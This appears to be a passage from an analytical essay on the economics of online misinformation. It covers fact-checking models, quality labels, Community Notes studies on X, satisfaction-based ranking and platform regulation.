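Without fact-checking, the click-seeking outlet makes no effort, because nobody learns whether its evidence was right and so effort brings no extra clicks. A fact-checker who sometimes reveals the truth gives the outlet a reason to make an effort. If its evidence turns out to be wrong, the reader becomes less confident that the outlet is conscientious, and stops clicking if that confidence falls below 40 percent. The table applies Odora's formulas to a reader who starts with 50 percent confidence.

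| Chance that the fact-checker reveals the truth | Conscientious outlet's evidence is right | Click-seeking outlet's evidence is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |

As the chance of a fact-check rises to about 51 percent, the click-seeking outlet's work improves, but above that level both kinds of outlet stop trying. Once the click-seeking outlet is nearly as careful as the conscientious one, the reader can learn little from an error about which kind made it. At 60 percent, if the reader expected the click-seeking outlet to be careful, an error would lower the reader's confidence only to 41 percent. The reader would keep clicking, so the outlet would have no reason to be careful. If the reader instead expected it to be careless, an error would expose it, so it would have a reason to be careful. Neither expectation can be correct.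 In the remaining equilibrium, neither outlet makes any effort and the reader ignores both.

The turning point depends on the outlet's reputation. If readers start with 55 percent confidence in the outlet, it comes when the fact-checker reveals the truth in only 17 percent of cases. If they start with 60 percent, a single error never lowers their confidence below 40 percent, so fact-checking has no effect on the click-seeking outlet. Odora considers only certain headline strategies and assumes that readers respond to reputation in an all-or-nothing way. The collapse might be more gradual if readers gave some corrected outlets a second chance.

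Readers may also reward accuracy less than these models assume. Capozza and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Chopra, Haaland and Roth in which fact-checking made people think a news source was more accurate, but hardly increased demand among people who already shared its politics.

### Labels and the outlets that would blur them

Reliable labels would make good sources easier to choose, and in Chujyo and colleagues' model quality can recover once the difficulty of choosing them falls below a threshold. But outlets can also affect how informative a label is. Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer (2025), in *Contesting fake news*, model two firms whose customers can't judge quality and rely on a label that ranks one firm above the other. Each firm can spend money to make the ranking more or less precise.

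Suppose customers differ in what they would pay for a perfect product, from nothing to $100, and each of two firms sells a product that could be anywhere from worthless to perfect. Without a label, the products look the same, and competition drives both prices down to cost, which is zero in the model. If a label ranks the better firm first 80 percent of the time, that firm earns an average of $6.00 per potential customer and the worse one earns $2.40. If the label is always right, they earn $10.88 and $1.36. Ignoring the cost of influencing the label, the worse firm therefore prefers a label that customers take seriously but that sometimes wrongly ranks it first.

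Rehsmann and colleagues find that the worse firm helps to make the label precise when customers value quality similarly. When customers differ enough in how much they value quality, the worse firm spreads what the paper calls "fake news" to blur the ranking. The label always remains better than chance because the better firm outspends the worse one. The model is about products in general, and each firm's quality is fixed, so it can't show whether labels would lead outlets to report more accurately. The worse firm in the model also gains from a label because it helps the firm escape a price war. An outlet that charges nothing wouldn't gain in this way, so a low-quality free outlet may have less reason to support a label.

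Another difficulty is that labelling some false headlines can make people think the unlabelled ones are more accurate, as Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand found in a 2020 study cited by Capozza and colleagues. That inference can be reasonable. If half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers label 20 of the false ones, 30 of the remaining 80 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is true rises from 50 to about 63 percent. But the 30 unlabelled falsehoods also become more credible, especially if readers assume that someone checked every headline. Partial labelling therefore reduces what a publisher gains from a falsehood that fact-checkers catch, but increases the gain from one they miss.

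### Notes that arrive after the clicks

The social media platform X lets users write Community Notes, which add context to posts they consider misleading. A note becomes public only if contributors who have usually disagreed with one another find it helpful. In January 2025, Meta announced a similar system to replace its third-party fact-checking programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, *The trust-consensus paradox*, 2025).

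Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, compared posts that received a public note with similar posts whose proposed notes never became public. After a note appeared, people reposted the post 61.2 percent less than they otherwise would have. Over a post's first 36 hours, however, notes prevented an average of only 14.9 percent of reposts. Half of the notes took more than 18 hours to appear, while a typical post received half of its reposts within about six hours. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes would have prevented 52.3 percent of reposts if they had all appeared two hours after the post.

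Notes mainly reduce the gain from misleading, much like the debunking that did best in Amini and colleagues' simulations. If income is proportional to reposts, a misleading post that would have earned $100 still earns about $85 after it receives a note. In an earlier draft, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) reported that X had shown the public only 10.1 percent of proposed notes. The requirement for agreement makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but probably also keeps many accurate notes about divisive subjects hidden.

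In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes also discourage people from posting misleading content again. They followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction, or the equivalent moment for accounts whose proposed notes stayed hidden. Corrected accounts didn't change how much they posted, with the estimate ruling out a fall of more than about 3 percent, and they didn't detectably post less misleading content. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material before the correction posted 10.2 percent more afterwards, and there was weaker evidence that their misleading posts increased too.

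These authors may have learned that a correction does them little harm. Capozza and colleagues describe a similar result on Twitter, where users mostly carried on as before after the platform removed their hateful posts. A note on one post won't necessarily drive away an account's followers. A note that reduced the reach of the account's later posts would threaten more of its income, but it would also punish honest mistakes more heavily.

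### Ranking by what people say they value

A platform could also reduce the gain from misleading readers by favoring content that people say was worth their time over content they are likely to click. Capozza and colleagues report that some platforms already rank content by both predicted engagement and predicted satisfaction, and that experiments suggest this makes users more satisfied. The experiments do not show how much weight firms give to satisfaction or whether the improvement lasts.

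Platforms have little data on satisfaction because they have to ask readers for it. If one reader in 1,000 answers a survey, an article with 20,000 readers gets 20 answers. If 12 of those 20 are satisfied, the true share of satisfied readers could easily be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. By contrast, the platform can record how long all 20,000 readers stayed. Survey answers also arrive late and come from people who are willing to fill in surveys. A platform can combine answers from many articles to predict satisfaction, but it then has to rely partly on the same behavioural data, such as reading time, that it was trying to look beyond.

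Language models may make it easier to judge content directly. Capozza and colleagues note that software trained on experts' ratings can now score articles for reliability at almost no cost, so a platform could rank by quality without waiting for readers' opinions. Such scores reflect the judgement of whoever supplied the ratings, and outlets would want to manipulate them for the same reason that the worse firm wants to blur its label.

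Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) estimate that readers value having their beliefs confirmed about as much as accuracy, according to Capozza and colleagues. A false story that confirms readers' beliefs could therefore score well in a satisfaction survey. But readers seem to want plainer news than engagement data suggest. When a news app let people choose how to present each story, the most popular option by far removed opinions and left only the facts, and almost nobody asked for more negative versions.

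That app also shows why a firm might not adopt such a feature. People who could customise their news were more satisfied but didn't read more, so an outlet funded by advertising would have gained nothing. Removing unpleasant content can cost a platform money. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users saw fewer advertisements and spent less time on the platforms, though they also posted less toxic content.

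A platform could profit from a ranking that lowers engagement if users stayed longer. Suppose it loses 5 percent of its users every month, so the average user stays for 20 months. If the new ranking cuts monthly income per user by 10 percent, users would have to stay for more than 22 months to make up for it, so the share leaving each month would have to fall below 4.5 percent. Subscriptions would make this easier, because subscribers pay the same even if they spend less time on the platform.

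Instagram's experience suggests that a firm may hesitate to adopt a change even when it knows the change helps its users. According to UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), the company tested hiding like counts between 2019 and 2021. Users felt less lonely and had fewer negative feelings, but Instagram made the change optional rather than the default. Optional changes may not reach many people. The European Union requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users, but Capozza and colleagues report that few people switch feeds voluntarily.

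Competition between platforms doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Addictive Platform Design*, Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) model a dominant platform and a smaller rival, where some users overlook the harm that content does them. When users leave the dominant platform, both platforms may show more harmful content, which can leave users worse off. Both platforms show less harmful content when fewer users overlook the harm.

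If a rule applies to every platform, none has to fear losing users to a rival that doesn't follow it. Capozza and colleagues cite evidence that toxic content fell after Germany required all major platforms to remove illegal posts. Accuracy would be harder to regulate this way, because a law would have to say who decides what is misleading, and a headline can mislead readers without containing a false statement.
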